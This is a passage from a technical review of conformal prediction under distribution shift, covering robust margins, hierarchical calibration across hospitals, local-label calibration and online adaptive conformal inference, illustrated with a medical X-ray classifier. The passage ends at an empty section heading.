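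Covariate shift doesn't need a worst-case margin if the operator can estimate it. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) corrects for it with likelihood-ratio weights and adds a margin only for changes in the relation between inputs and answers. In simulations with 50 input variables, weights alone fell short of the 90% coverage target because that relation had also changed. A single margin for both kinds of change often produced infinite intervals. The combined method came close to 90% when given the true radius of 0.01 for the change in that relation.

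The difference comes from how the radii add up. Under the strongest covariate shift tested, a single margin needs a Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.65. That radius requires the 99.994th percentile, which takes about 17,000 calibration examples to estimate, and the experiment had 1,000. A radius of 0.01 requires only about the 94th percentile. The combined method still depends on good weights, so it has the same trouble as other weighted methods when the sites barely overlap.

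Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reduce the margin in a different way. They measure a visible feature of the new environment, such as traffic density, and generate synthetic calibration data to match it. The margin then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic data and the real environment, though someone still has to decide how large that difference could be.

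An operator with data from several sites can also replace the distance limit with a list of sites and choose a threshold that works at all of them, but the answer sets can grow as the list gets longer. In one experiment in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026), increasing the number of source distributions from 2 to 10 enlarged the average set from 1.51 to 1.92 answers with the method that gave the smallest sets of the three, and from 2.31 to 4.56 with the method that gave the largest.

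### Where does the radius come from?

Every margin in this section depends on a number that cannot be obtained from the old site's calibration data. Similarly, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) points out that without repeated observations of a given input or strong structural assumptions, there is no distribution-free guarantee that the chosen set contains the true outcome distribution for that input.

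The obvious way to set the margin is to use past differences between sites. A company that has installed its classifier at 19 hospitals could measure how far each one was from the calibration data and use the largest distance. If hospitals were exchangeable draws from one population, the chance that the next one is farther away than all 19 would be at most 1 in 20. *Conformal-DRO* (2026) makes this type of assumption by treating the distributions themselves as exchangeable. But the twentieth hospital may be the first in a new country or the first to treat children, and then the earlier distances are little help in predicting how far away it will be. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the radius of a Kullback–Leibler ball by conformal calibration, which is also valid only if the calibration examples are exchangeable with the new ones.

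Cauchois and colleagues instead search the calibration data for large groups of similar inputs (a third of all cases, for example) on which the model does badly, and raise the threshold until coverage reaches the target even there. They then report the radius that corresponds to this threshold. They argue that future data could well shift by as much as the existing data already vary. They call the method well motivated but heuristic, and describe the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, improvements from tuning on the old site did not predict improvements under hard shift (a rank correlation of 0.04), which is a reason for caution about choices based on old data.

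Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper limit on the radius from a small labelled sample at the new site. Without labels, they suggest calculating prediction sets for a range of radii and letting the user choose between robustness and precision. The second option shows the hospital how many more patients it would have to refer for each increase in the radius, but not which radius is large enough.

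Critics can fairly object that a guarantee based on an arbitrary radius is weak. Defenders reply that the ordinary threshold also assumes a radius, of zero. Cauchois and colleagues argue that the usual random split of one dataset makes the calibration and test data exchangeable and so overstates later performance. An operator who states a radius of 0.05 makes an assumption that others can dispute and later labels can refute. For example, if coverage at the new site is 12 points lower than at the old one, after allowing for sampling error, the radius was too small.

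This reply justifies stating a radius, but a margin with a stated radius can still cause unnecessary referrals, because it raises the threshold at every site, including those where nothing has changed. At the first hospital, the threshold of 0.91 is set for 95% coverage although the doctors asked for 90%, so the radiologists there get extra referrals in order to protect other hospitals. The margin also doesn't change how the score ranks patients. If the classifier is 97% confident on the second hospital's blurry images, a threshold of 0.91 sends more borderline images to the radiologists but not the blurry ones.

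## How many calibration sites, and how much local data, are enough?

A company that has labelled X-rays from 19 hospitals can measure how much the scores vary from one hospital to the next and use that variation, instead of a guessed radius, to set the threshold for a 20th. This requires the 20 hospitals to be exchangeable draws from one population of hospitals. X-rays from the same hospital may still resemble one another, and two hospitals may differ in any way.

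Lee and colleagues call this condition *hierarchical exchangeability*. Reordering the sites, or the cases within a site, must leave the joint distribution of the data unchanged. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) introduced conformal methods for this setting. In its model, each site's distribution is a random draw from a population of distributions, and each case is a random draw from its site's distribution.

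### Why sites count for more than cases

The simplest workable method from Dunn and colleagues picks one random case from each calibration site and discards the rest. The remaining scores and the new patient's score are then exchangeable in the ordinary sense, so split conformal prediction works as usual. If 19 hospitals supply 10,000 X-rays each, the method keeps only 19 of the 190,000 scores, which is just enough for a 5% target. The threshold also depends heavily on which images are drawn.

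Hierarchical conformal prediction, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, keeps every case. With K calibration sites and Nₖ cases at site k, it uses the shares

1 / ((K + 1) Nₖ) for each score from site k, and 1 / (K + 1) for an extra score at infinity.

These shares determine the threshold the same way the likelihood-ratio weights did. Every hospital has the same total weight, whether it supplied 200 X-rays or 50,000.

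The proof follows the one for reweighting, but mixes whole hospitals instead of single X-rays. Each of the K + 1 hospitals is equally likely to be the new one, and the new patient is equally likely to be any patient there, so the new score is a random draw from the weighted scores of all K + 1 hospitals. The new hospital's unknown scores all count as infinite. Coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

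With K calibration sites, the calibration scores together hold K/(K + 1) of the weight, so the threshold is finite only if K is at least 1/α − 1. A target α of 10% requires 9 sites, 5% requires 19 and 1% requires 99. Ordinary split conformal prediction requires the same numbers of individual examples, but here each site is a whole hospital. With 18 hospitals and a 5% target, every prediction set is the full label set, even if each hospital has labelled a million images.

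With 19 hospitals, the finite scores hold exactly 95% of the weight, so the threshold has to be the largest score from any hospital. A single typing error can therefore determine the threshold. If someone records "no pneumonia" for a patient whom the classifier correctly gave a 99.9% probability of pneumonia, the true-answer score is 0.999, and the system at the new hospital will act only when it is more than 99.9% confident.

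The threshold becomes less extreme as sites are added. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) point out that with K calibration sites, the method's target coverage is effectively (1 − α)/K above the nominal level. The table uses their formula to show the highest average miss rate the method allows at the calibration sites.

| Calibration sites | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
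|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | No finite threshold | No finite threshold |
| 19 | 5.3% | 0% | No finite threshold |
| 50 | 8.2% | 3.1% | No finite threshold |
| 99 | 9.1% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 500 | 9.8% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

This caution is reasonable. Suppose one hospital in 20 has a scanner whose images the classifier always misreads with high confidence. A random sample of 19 hospitals has a 38% chance of including none of these. The classifier would then look excellent on the calibration data, and more images from the same 19 hospitals would strengthen that false impression.

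In simulations with an 80% coverage target, Lee and colleagues compared their method with an earlier version that omits the weight at infinity. With 10 calibration groups of two cases each, coverage was 85.5% with the weight and 76.6% without it. The weight mattered much less with 50 groups of five, where coverage was 81.3% with it and 79.5% without it.

Few datasets have enough sites for strict targets. The intensive-care study by You and colleagues had 82 hospitals but used most of them for training, choosing the patient groups and testing, which left only about eight for calibration. With so few, hierarchical conformal prediction would have returned full sets for every patient at the study's 10% target.

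Having just enough sites may not help much either. Mallick and colleagues predicted the incomes of recent immigrants in one California district using data from 20 other districts, some of which they used to fit the model. With a 90% coverage target, the hierarchical intervals covered 98.3% of incomes but were $531,000 wide on average.

### Most sites instead of the average site

The hierarchical guarantee is an average over new hospitals as well as over patients. A threshold can therefore meet a 10% miscoverage target with 97.5% coverage at four out of five hospitals and 60% at the fifth, where it misses the correct diagnosis for 40% of patients.

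The average weights every hospital equally, so an operator can't check it by pooling test patients, because the largest hospitals would dominate. You et al. show that pooling also distorts results for groups of patients. A group's pooled error is weighted toward its error at the hospitals where the group is most common. This weighting explains why, with boosted trees, separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement narrowed the pooled coverage gap by 0.34 percentage points but widened the average gap within hospitals.

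Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, aim for a guarantee about individual sites:

P(the sets cover at least a share 1 − α of the new site's cases) ≥ 1 − δ.

With α and δ both at 10%, a new hospital has at least a 90% chance of having at least 90% of its patients covered. The split version of their method takes a quantile of quantiles:

1. Fit the model on some of the sites and keep the other K for calibration.
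2. At each calibration site, sort the nᵢ scores and take the ⌈(nᵢ+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest. This is the threshold that split conformal prediction would choose for that site alone.
3. Sort these K thresholds and use the ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest at the new site.

Suppose nine hospitals have these thresholds of their own for 90% coverage:

0.52, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.85, 0.97

For δ = 20%, the method uses the eighth smallest threshold, 0.85. For δ = 10%, it uses 0.97, and for δ = 5% it has no finite threshold. The proof applies the same ranking argument to hospitals. The tenth hospital's own threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so with probability at least 80% it is at most the eighth smallest of the other nine.

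The minimum number of sites is now 1/δ − 1, where δ is the share of sites that may fall short. Each site also needs at least 1/α − 1 cases. Nine hospitals with nine labelled X-rays each are therefore just enough for 90% coverage at 90% of hospitals. To get the same result from the average guarantee, an operator would have to lower the target miss rate from 10% to 1%, which requires 99 hospitals. If the average miss rate is at most 1%, at most a tenth of hospitals can have a miss rate above 10%, since otherwise those hospitals alone would push the average over 1%.

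The guarantee does not limit how low coverage can fall at the hospitals that miss the target. Duchi and colleagues also show that a useful guarantee for each new site is essentially impossible without further assumptions.

The threshold can also be far too strict for an easy site. If the tenth hospital resembles the one with a threshold of 0.52, the system could report any diagnosis with more than 52% confidence and still have 90% coverage. But because one of the other nine hospitals was hard, the shared threshold is 0.97, and the system refers every patient whose diagnosis has less than 97% confidence.

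Duchi and colleagues tested their methods on two collections of data:

- **Dopamine sensors.** The task was to estimate dopamine concentrations between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar from the current through an electrode. Each of the 15 electrodes counted as a site and had about 20,000 measurements. The researchers used five for training and calibration and ten for testing.
- **Wildlife cameras.** The task was to identify 57 species in photographs from 219 camera locations, with an average of 874 images each. The researchers used 50 locations for training and calibration and 169 for testing.

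The methods achieved the promised coverage on the sensor data, but for one set of tests the researchers set δ at 33% because smaller values gave intervals from 0 to 2,000 whatever the value of α. For the split version, the cause was the small number of sites. It divides the five electrodes between training and calibration, which leaves at most three for calibration, and three sites can't support a δ below 25%, even though the five electrodes supplied 100,000 measurements.

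A second version, based on the jackknife, does not divide the sites. It refits the model once for each site, leaving that site out and calibrating on it, so every site is used for both fitting and calibration. Its intervals have to span the predictions of all the refitted models, so they widen as models are added. With five electrodes, it gave narrower intervals than the split version, but with 50 camera locations it gave larger sets. On both datasets, sets were particularly large on average when δ was small, because one or two unusual sites then determined the threshold for all the others.

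### Calibrating on labels from the new site

A hospital that labels some of its own X-rays does not need to assume anything about other hospitals. If it picks the patients at random and the classifier was not trained on their images, ordinary split conformal prediction applies, and 19 labelled X-rays are enough for a finite threshold at a 5% target. Without local labels, the same target requires 19 other hospitals for calibration.

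The true coverage of a threshold based on so few labels varies widely, as with the first hospital's 19 scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, gives the variance as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many labels. The next table shows the results for a 90% target.

| Local labels | Distribution of coverage | Middle 90% of thresholds | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
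|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beta(19, 2) | 78% to 98% | 39% | 18% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 85% to 94% | 45% | 6% |
| 1,000 | Beta(901, 100) | 88% to 92% | 48% | Below 0.01% |

As the number of local labels grows, the chance that a site's coverage falls below 90% rises toward one half, but the shortfalls become tiny. If a company installs its system at 100 hospitals and calibrates each on 20 local labels, it should expect about seven to have coverage below 80%, even though average coverage meets the target.

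A hospital can reduce this risk by choosing a higher score as its threshold. With 29 labels, for example, using the largest score as the threshold gives at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 29 scores fall below the true 90th percentile is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

Checking whether a threshold achieves its target coverage also requires labeled cases. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of coverage over a finite batch of future cases. If a hospital with a 90% target calibrates on 100 patients and then checks the next 100, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the true coverage. A result of 86% would therefore be weak evidence that something had changed.

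Local calibration corrects the cut-off but not how the scores rank the cases. If the scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones on the second hospital's blurry images, a local threshold can meet a 10% target only by referring about two thirds of the patients.

### Adding a few local labels to data from other sites

With 20 labels, a hospital knows something about its own patients but not enough to set a precise threshold. Duchi and colleagues use such a sample to adjust the scale of the scores at each site, which they call resizing. They draw the same number of labelled cases from every calibration site as they have from the new one. A site's resizing factor is a score near the top of its sample, and with the 20 or 30 labels in their experiments it is the largest score. They divide each calibration site's remaining scores by that site's factor, find the quantile of quantiles as before,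 and multiply the result by the new site's factor.

Suppose the largest error among 30 test readings is 60 nanomolar at a steady electrode and 600 nanomolar at an erratic one. If the quantile of quantiles for the resized errors is 0.9, the steady electrode gets intervals of ±54 nanomolar and the erratic one gets ±540 nanomolar. Without resizing, erratic electrodes in the calibration data could make the intervals wide for both. The guarantee still holds because every site goes through the same steps, which keeps the resized thresholds exchangeable.

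In the experiments, 30 labels per electrode and 20 per camera location reduced the average set size without breaking the guarantee. On the sensor data, resizing helped at moderate coverage targets but hardly at all when the target was close to 100%. An unbounded score, such as the negative logarithm of the probability, would suit resizing better than one minus the probability. The latter cannot exceed 1, so the largest of 20 such scores may be close to 1 at every hospital, and dividing by it would change little.

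Mallick and colleagues adapt hierarchical conformal prediction to the same situation. The hospital can't simply add its 20 labelled cases to the calibration data as another site, because the number 20 reflects when someone decided to start making predictions, while the other hospitals' totals arose in some other way. The method therefore borrows a size:

1. Pick a pool of reference sites that each have more cases than the new site has labels. Use the remaining sites to train the model.
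2. Choose one site from the pool at random as a donor. Treat the new site as if it had the donor's number of cases, and remove the donor from the calibration data.
3. At the new site and every calibration site, use the same small number of cases, half the number of local labels, to adjust the model's predictions to that site.
4. Use the other cases as calibration scores. At the new site, put an infinite score in place of each case that nobody has labelled yet.

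Local labels therefore replace part of the weight at infinity. In a simulation with 20 reference sites of 21 cases each, ordinary hierarchical prediction kept 10 sites for calibration, so its weight at infinity was 1/11, or 9.1%. Because this exceeded the 5% miscoverage target, its intervals were infinite. With 15 local labels, the new method reduced the weight to 4.3% and gave finite intervals, with 98% coverage and an average width of 21.3. With 20 labels, coverage was 95% and the average width was 15.8.

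These sites were very small. If each hospital had 2,000 cases, 20 labels would leave nearly all of the new site's weight at infinity. A company could avoid this by using only 21 randomly chosen X-rays from each calibration hospital, but it would lose the information in the remaining X-rays.

For the Californian incomes, the intervals narrowed quickly as local answers came in.

| Answers from the new district | Coverage (90% target) | Average width |
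|---|---|---|
| None (hierarchical prediction) | 98.3% | $531,000 |
| 5 | 97.0% | $316,000 |
| 10 | 96.3% | $248,000 |
| 15 | 95.0% | $201,000 |
| 20 | 93.8% | $175,000 |

A method that used only the 20 local answers, half for training and half for calibration, gave intervals that averaged $211,000 in width. With fewer answers, the average width was infinite. Data from other districts were therefore still useful, but even five local answers narrowed the intervals by about 40%.

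Much of the gain came from better predictions. In another simulation with 20 local labels, Mallick and colleagues got an average width of 26.7 when they used all the labels for calibration and 13.6 when they used half to correct the model. Coverage was 89% in both cases.

### Labels for every possible answer

A hospital may want 90% coverage both among patients who have pneumonia and among those who don't. Overall coverage doesn't provide this. In the intensive-care study, for example, the prediction sets missed most deaths. To get both, the hospital needs a separate threshold for each diagnosis and enough labels to set it.

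*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* works out how many. To have confidence 1 − δ that all K classes (here K counts the possible answers) have coverage of at least 1 − α, its method needs at least

log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α)

labels per class, rounded up, before any threshold is finite. For 90% coverage with 95% confidence, this is 42 for two diagnoses, 74 for 60 classes and 91 for 345. The number per class grows slowly, but the total for 345 classes is over 31,000.

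Rare answers require even more labels. The hospital doesn't know in advance which patients have pneumonia, so if one in ten does, it has to label about 420 X-rays to find 42 cases. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest, labeling 31,000 randomly chosen examples still left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

A finite threshold may still be much too high. The paper proves that the number of labels per class needed to place every threshold within ε of its ideal value grows as log(K)/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The matching lower bound applies when the operator fixes the number of labels for each class in advance, so a scheme that chooses what to label next based on earlier results might need fewer. The bound is also about threshold accuracy, so it doesn't establish how many labels are needed to keep the average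 prediction set small.

The experiments suggest that a few local labels can be worse than none when an operator spreads them over many classes. The task was to recognise 60 human actions performed by people who were not in the training data, and the researchers measured average coverage among the worst-covered tenth of actions. Separate thresholds for each action scored 79.3% when set from the old data, with 4.6 answers per set, and 75.7% when set from 19 new labels per action, with 7.0 answers per set. The new thresholds overtook the old ones only at about 42 labels per action, or 2,500 in total. Even with all the available labels, the score was 83.6%, because the worst tenth was chosen after the test and so included actions that scored low by chance. With 99 labels per action, the high-confidence thresholds produced sets 2.9 times as large as those from ordinary local calibration.

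But reusing old thresholds wasn't safe either. On recordings from a different sensor, separate thresholds set on the old data covered only 49% of cases overall, and almost none for the worst-covered action.

### Is the next site a fair draw?

If the company's first 19 customers were teaching hospitals with new scanners and their own engineers, and the twentieth is a rural clinic, the 20 sites are not exchangeable, because the kind of site is related to when it joined. The company would learn little about rural clinics even from 500 teaching hospitals. The same problem arises if only hospitals with good record-keeping can supply labelled data.

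The number of sites can also overstate the number of independent examples. If the 19 hospitals belong to three chains, each with its own scanners and reporting rules, and the next hospital belongs to a fourth chain, the company has only three independent examples. Hierarchical conformal prediction would need four to support even a 20% target. The method from Mallick and colleagues also assumes that a site's number of cases is unrelated to its data distribution, which is doubtful if large hospitals receive the most difficult patients.

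The experiments provide little evidence about how often these assumptions hold in practice. Duchi and colleagues chose their training electrodes and camera locations at random, and Mallick and colleagues drew their districts at random, which made the sites exchangeable by design. A harder and more realistic test would calibrate on the earliest customers and measure coverage at later ones.

*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) replaces the assumption about sites with one about cases, namely that sites differ only by covariate shift. For each new X-ray, the method picks the calibration hospital with the most similar images and gives those images the most weight in setting the threshold. The new hospital then doesn't have to be typical. Its elderly patients could resemble those at one calibration hospital and its younger patients those at another. The guarantee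 is approximate, though, and the method has the same limits as others that assume covariate shift.

A company can test whether its customers are exchangeable once new hospitals have labelled enough cases to estimate their own thresholds. If the hospitals are exchangeable, the twentieth has a 1 in 20 chance of needing a higher threshold than all of the first 19, so one such result is weak evidence against exchangeability. The chance that the twentieth and twenty-first both need higher thresholds than all of the first 19 is only 1 in 210. If both do, the company has good reason to treat its later customers as a separate population, for which it has data from only two sites.

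## Can a threshold correct itself from outcomes at the new site?

A hospital that calibrates once on its first 100 labelled X-rays can't correct a threshold that is wrong or that goes out of date when the scanner changes. If the hospital learns each patient's true diagnosis before the next X-ray arrives, it can use the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which adjusts the threshold after each outcome. (Many hospitals would learn only some of the diagnoses, which raises separate problems.) The method's guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if someone picks the cases to defeat the system. But it only limits the average miss rate over a sequence of patients that may have to be long.

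### How the update works

The method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed target error in the threshold formula with a working level αₜ that changes from patient to patient. The threshold for patient t is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores, so a lower working level means a higher threshold and larger prediction sets. Once the hospital knows the diagnosis, the method sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errorₜ),

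where errorₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the value in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

The working level can leave the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the method returns the full set, which can't miss, so the level rises again, and above 1 it returns an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls. Since each step is smaller than γ, the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

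The rest of the proof is a telescoping sum. When we add up the updates for T patients, all the levels in between cancel, which leaves

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), for t = T.

The left side can't be larger than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ in either direction, so dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This argument does not depend on the classifier or the quality of its scores. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024) point out in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* that even random prediction sets would satisfy the bound, as long as the predictor returns the full set at levels of 0 or below and an empty set at levels of 1 or above.

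### Long streams and short visits

If the working level starts at 0.1, the bound is 181/T. The average miss rate is then within about 36 percentage points of the target after 500 patients and within 2 points after 10,000. The bound is weak at 500 patients, since it allows any miss rate up to 46%.

The same sum gives a tighter limit on excess misses, which are the dangerous error. The working level can fall only 0.1 before full sets begin, so the number of misses can exceed 10% of patients by at most 20.9 (0.1045/0.005), however long the sequence is. The published bound is looser because it also limits how far misses can fall below 10%, and the level can rise much further before empty sets begin.

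| Patients seen | Published bound on the distance from the target | Most misses possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No useful limit | 20 (100%) |
| 50 | No useful limit | 25 (50%) |
| 100 | No useful limit | 30 (30%) |
| 500 | 36 points | 70 (14%) |
| 1,000 | 18 points | 120 (12%) |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 1,020 (10.2%) |

The sets can therefore miss for every patient in a visit of 20, though most sites would be less extreme. Gibbs and Candès analyse a simplified case in which the miss rate changes linearly with the working level on each side of the correct value. Suppose a new site needs a working level of 0.02 for a 10% miss rate. At the starting level of 0.1, about 17% of its sets miss, and the excess over 10% halves roughly every 150 patients. The average miss rate is 16% over the first 100 patients and 13% over the first 500.

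A company could carry the working level from one site to the next instead of restarting it, but an easy site can then make the next one more dangerous. Suppose the classifier is right and very confident about all 800 patients at one site, so the working level climbs to 0.5. At the next site, it would take 112 misses in a row to bring the level below 0, so all 100 patients in a visit could be misses. The miss rate over all 900 patients would still be 11%, close to the target. Restarting at 0.1 would limit the second site to 30 misses, but it would also discard anything useful from the first.

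A larger step size makes the system react faster. With γ = 0.05, a visit of 100 patients can have at most 12 misses. But three misses in quick succession can push the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the system then has to refer the next seven patients even if the misses were bad luck.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting the daily volatility of 12 stocks over long periods, refitting the forecasting model every day. They showed detailed results for four stocks where a fixed level had clearly failed. For those four, the adaptive method's coverage over any two-year window stayed within the range expected from chance alone, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Few deployments offer such a long record at one site, and even with daily stock data, the 2-point guarantee would take about 40 years of trading days.

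### Nine full sets and one wrong report

At some new site, every finite threshold could exclude the true diagnosis. The scanner there might distort images so that the classifier is confidently wrong about every patient, and the true diagnosis always scores higher than anything in the calibration data. Any finite threshold would then leave only the wrong answer in the set, so the system would report it.

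The first 23 patients get wrong reports, which lowers the working level from 0.1 to −0.0035. The system then refers patients by returning full sets, and each full set raises the level by 0.0005. When the level is back at 0, the threshold becomes finite again and the next patient gets a wrong report. That report lowers the level by 0.0045, and it takes nine full sets to bring it back to 0. The system settles into a cycle of nine referrals and one wrong report.

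Coverage in this cycle is exactly 90%, as the theory predicts, but the abstention rate is also 90% and selective risk is 100%. Of the first 1,000 patients, 120 get a report, and all 120 reports are wrong.

At this site only a full set contains the true answer, so 90% coverage requires full sets for 90% of patients, and no other way of adjusting the threshold could reach it with fewer. If the miss rate also has to settle at 10%, the remaining sets must leave out the true answer.

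The problem is milder at less extreme sites. The update controls the share of all patients whose prediction sets miss the true label, but the resulting selective risk depends on the scores. The table shows where the method would settle at four sites and the minimum abstention needed for a selective risk of 10%.

| Site | Coverage | Abstention | Selective risk | Minimum abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
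| The classifier is always right | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| First hospital | 90% | 20% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Second hospital, confident on blurry images | 90% | 67% | 30% | 22% |
| Every finite threshold misses | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the method keeps lowering the threshold until one set in ten is empty, so the system refers patients whom it would have diagnosed correctly. In the third row, confidence doesn't separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The method reduces misses to 100 per 1,000 patients by cutting reports from 800 to 333, but 30% of the reports are still wrong.

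*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) points out that a schedule that ignores the data also meets the long-run target if it gives the largest possible set for nine cases in ten and the smallest for the rest. If the smallest set is empty, this schedule would refer everyone, so it would do less harm than adaptive conformal inference at the site where every finite threshold misses.

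The paper proposes a second test, low regret, to rule out such schedules. Regret is an algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight, where the loss penalises thresholds that are too high or too low. This test rejects the blind schedule at ordinary sites, but not at sites where the best fixed threshold itself produces full sets.

### Choosing the step size

The right step size depends on how fast the data change, which the operator doesn't know in advance. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) runs several copies of the method in parallel, each with its own step size. After every outcome, each copy's loss is calculated from the distance between its working level and the level at which the set would only just have included the true answer. Copies with small recent losses get more weight, and the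 method picks one at random in proportion to the weights. An earlier mixture, AgACI, weighs the whole history about equally, so it can be slow to switch to a larger step after a long quiet period. This is a drawback for a system that has just moved to a new hospital.

Bastani and colleagues argued that adaptive conformal inference may reach its coverage target merely by reacting to past mistakes. The working level could swing between far too high and far too low, with the errors cancelling out on average. Gibbs and Candès also address this criticism, reporting evidence that their mixture does not behave this way.

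Other methods remove the step size by borrowing from the theory of gambling. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) turns the choice of interval width into an investment problem with two imaginary stocks. With a 10% target, the first stock pays ten times the stake when an interval misses, the second pays 1.11 times the stake when an interval covers, and each pays nothing otherwise. Both break even at a miss rate of 10%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) takes a related approach and states that coverage can be below the target in finite samples, although usually only slightly. Such a shortfall would matter most on short visits.

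A step size that shrinks over time addresses a different weakness, which is that a constant step keeps the threshold moving even when the data are stable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) explain in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* why a tight limit on the long-run average makes this worse. Suppose a threshold is exactly right, so every patient has a 10% chance of a miss. Over a million patients, the number of misses would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 allows at most 21 misses above the expected 100,000. It can do that only by raising the threshold after an unlucky run, even though the threshold was already right.

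Gui and colleagues study a version that updates the threshold directly, with a step of c/t^(1−β) for patient t. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the miss rate after T patients is within (B + c)/c × T^(−β) of the target, whatever the data. For scores between 0 and 1, c = 1 and β = 0.4, this bound is 17 percentage points after 500 patients and 5 after 10,000. If the data come from one stable distribution and β is below 0.5, the threshold also converges to the correct value, under mild conditions on the scores.

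They prove that 0.5 is the boundary. If the long-run limit shrinks no faster than 1/√T, an algorithm can satisfy it on any sequence and still perform about as well, in order of magnitude, as split conformal prediction on stable data. Any tighter limit forces additional errors on stable data. Their algorithm uses ordinary split conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running total of misses is about to break the limit.

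A shrinking step size has to restart at each new site. By the 10,000th patient, the step in the example above is 0.004, so raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.91 would take almost 50 misses in a row.

### Keeping the sets small

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani introduced conformal PID control in 2023, borrowing from the controllers that keep industrial machinery at a set temperature or speed. *Bellman Conformal Inference* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as adding two terms to the basic update. One responds to the accumulated error, steadying coverage and making infinite intervals less likely, and the other forecasts the next scores from past ones.

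Each day, Yang and colleagues' own method uses forecasts for the next three days to choose the working levels that minimise the expected total length of the intervals plus a penalty for missing too often. The weight of the penalty rises after a miss and falls after a hit. If the weight reaches a fixed maximum, the method returns an infinite interval. This safeguard gives it a long-run guarantee like that of adaptive conformal inference, but the method would also reproduce the nine-to-one cycle at a site where every finite interval misses.

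The comparison of the three methods used daily Google searches for "deep learning", with a 10% target. The other two methods were tuned to match the stability of adaptive conformal inference at a large step size (0.1) and a small one (0.008). The average interval lengths exclude infinite intervals.

| Method | Miss rate, large step | Average length, large step | Infinite intervals, large step | Average length, small step | Infinite intervals, small step |
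|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 10.2% | 6.35 | 2.8% | 5.92 | 0% |
| PID control | 10.9% | 7.94 | 0% | 7.61 | 0% |
| Bellman conformal inference | 10.4% | 4.79 | 0% | 4.45 | 0% |

With the small step size, adaptive conformal inference no longer produced infinite intervals, but the standard deviation of its local miss rate grew from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Planning over seven to nine days instead of three made the Bellman intervals only slightly shorter, and up to 5% or 6% of them became infinite on some datasets. Yang and colleagues chose their method's settings partly on the data they tested it on, so an operator at a new site should expect weaker results. When the forecasts were already well calibrated, as for stock volatility, adaptive conformal inference gave the shortest intervals.

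Prediction sets can also be too large because the calibration scores are out of date. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) refits the model after every outcome and recalculates the error on each past case with that case left out of the fit. The calibration scores then describe the current model rather than earlier ones. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, the relation between inputs and answers changed abruptly after the first 250. With a 90% target, the ordinary update on the same type of model had 95.5% coverage and an average width of 4.13, while the recalculated scores gave 90.5% coverage and an average width of 2.89.

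The technique is fast enough only for certain regression models, where a formula gives the leave-one-out errors without refitting the model for each case. Jun and Ohn used kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number from similar past cases, so their results don't carry over directly to a neural network that classifies X-rays. They also had 250 labelled cases before the test began.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, Principato and Stoltz (2026) make interval length an explicit second goal. They describe prediction as a repeated game in which the learner picks a working level and an opponent picks the outcome. Each round has one payoff for coverage and one for length. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability describes when a player can force the long-run averages of several payoffs into a target region, whatever the opponent does.

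With n calibration scores, only n + 2 working levels give different intervals, so with the hospital's 19 scores the learner would have 21 choices. The strategy guarantees coverage against any opponent, and its guarantee on length improves if the opponent is less than fully hostile. Principato and Stoltz cite a proof by Srinivas (2026) that no useful limit on length is possible for arbitrary data. An operator who wants small sets as well as coverage therefore has to assume something about the site.

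### Correcting the error rate among the reports

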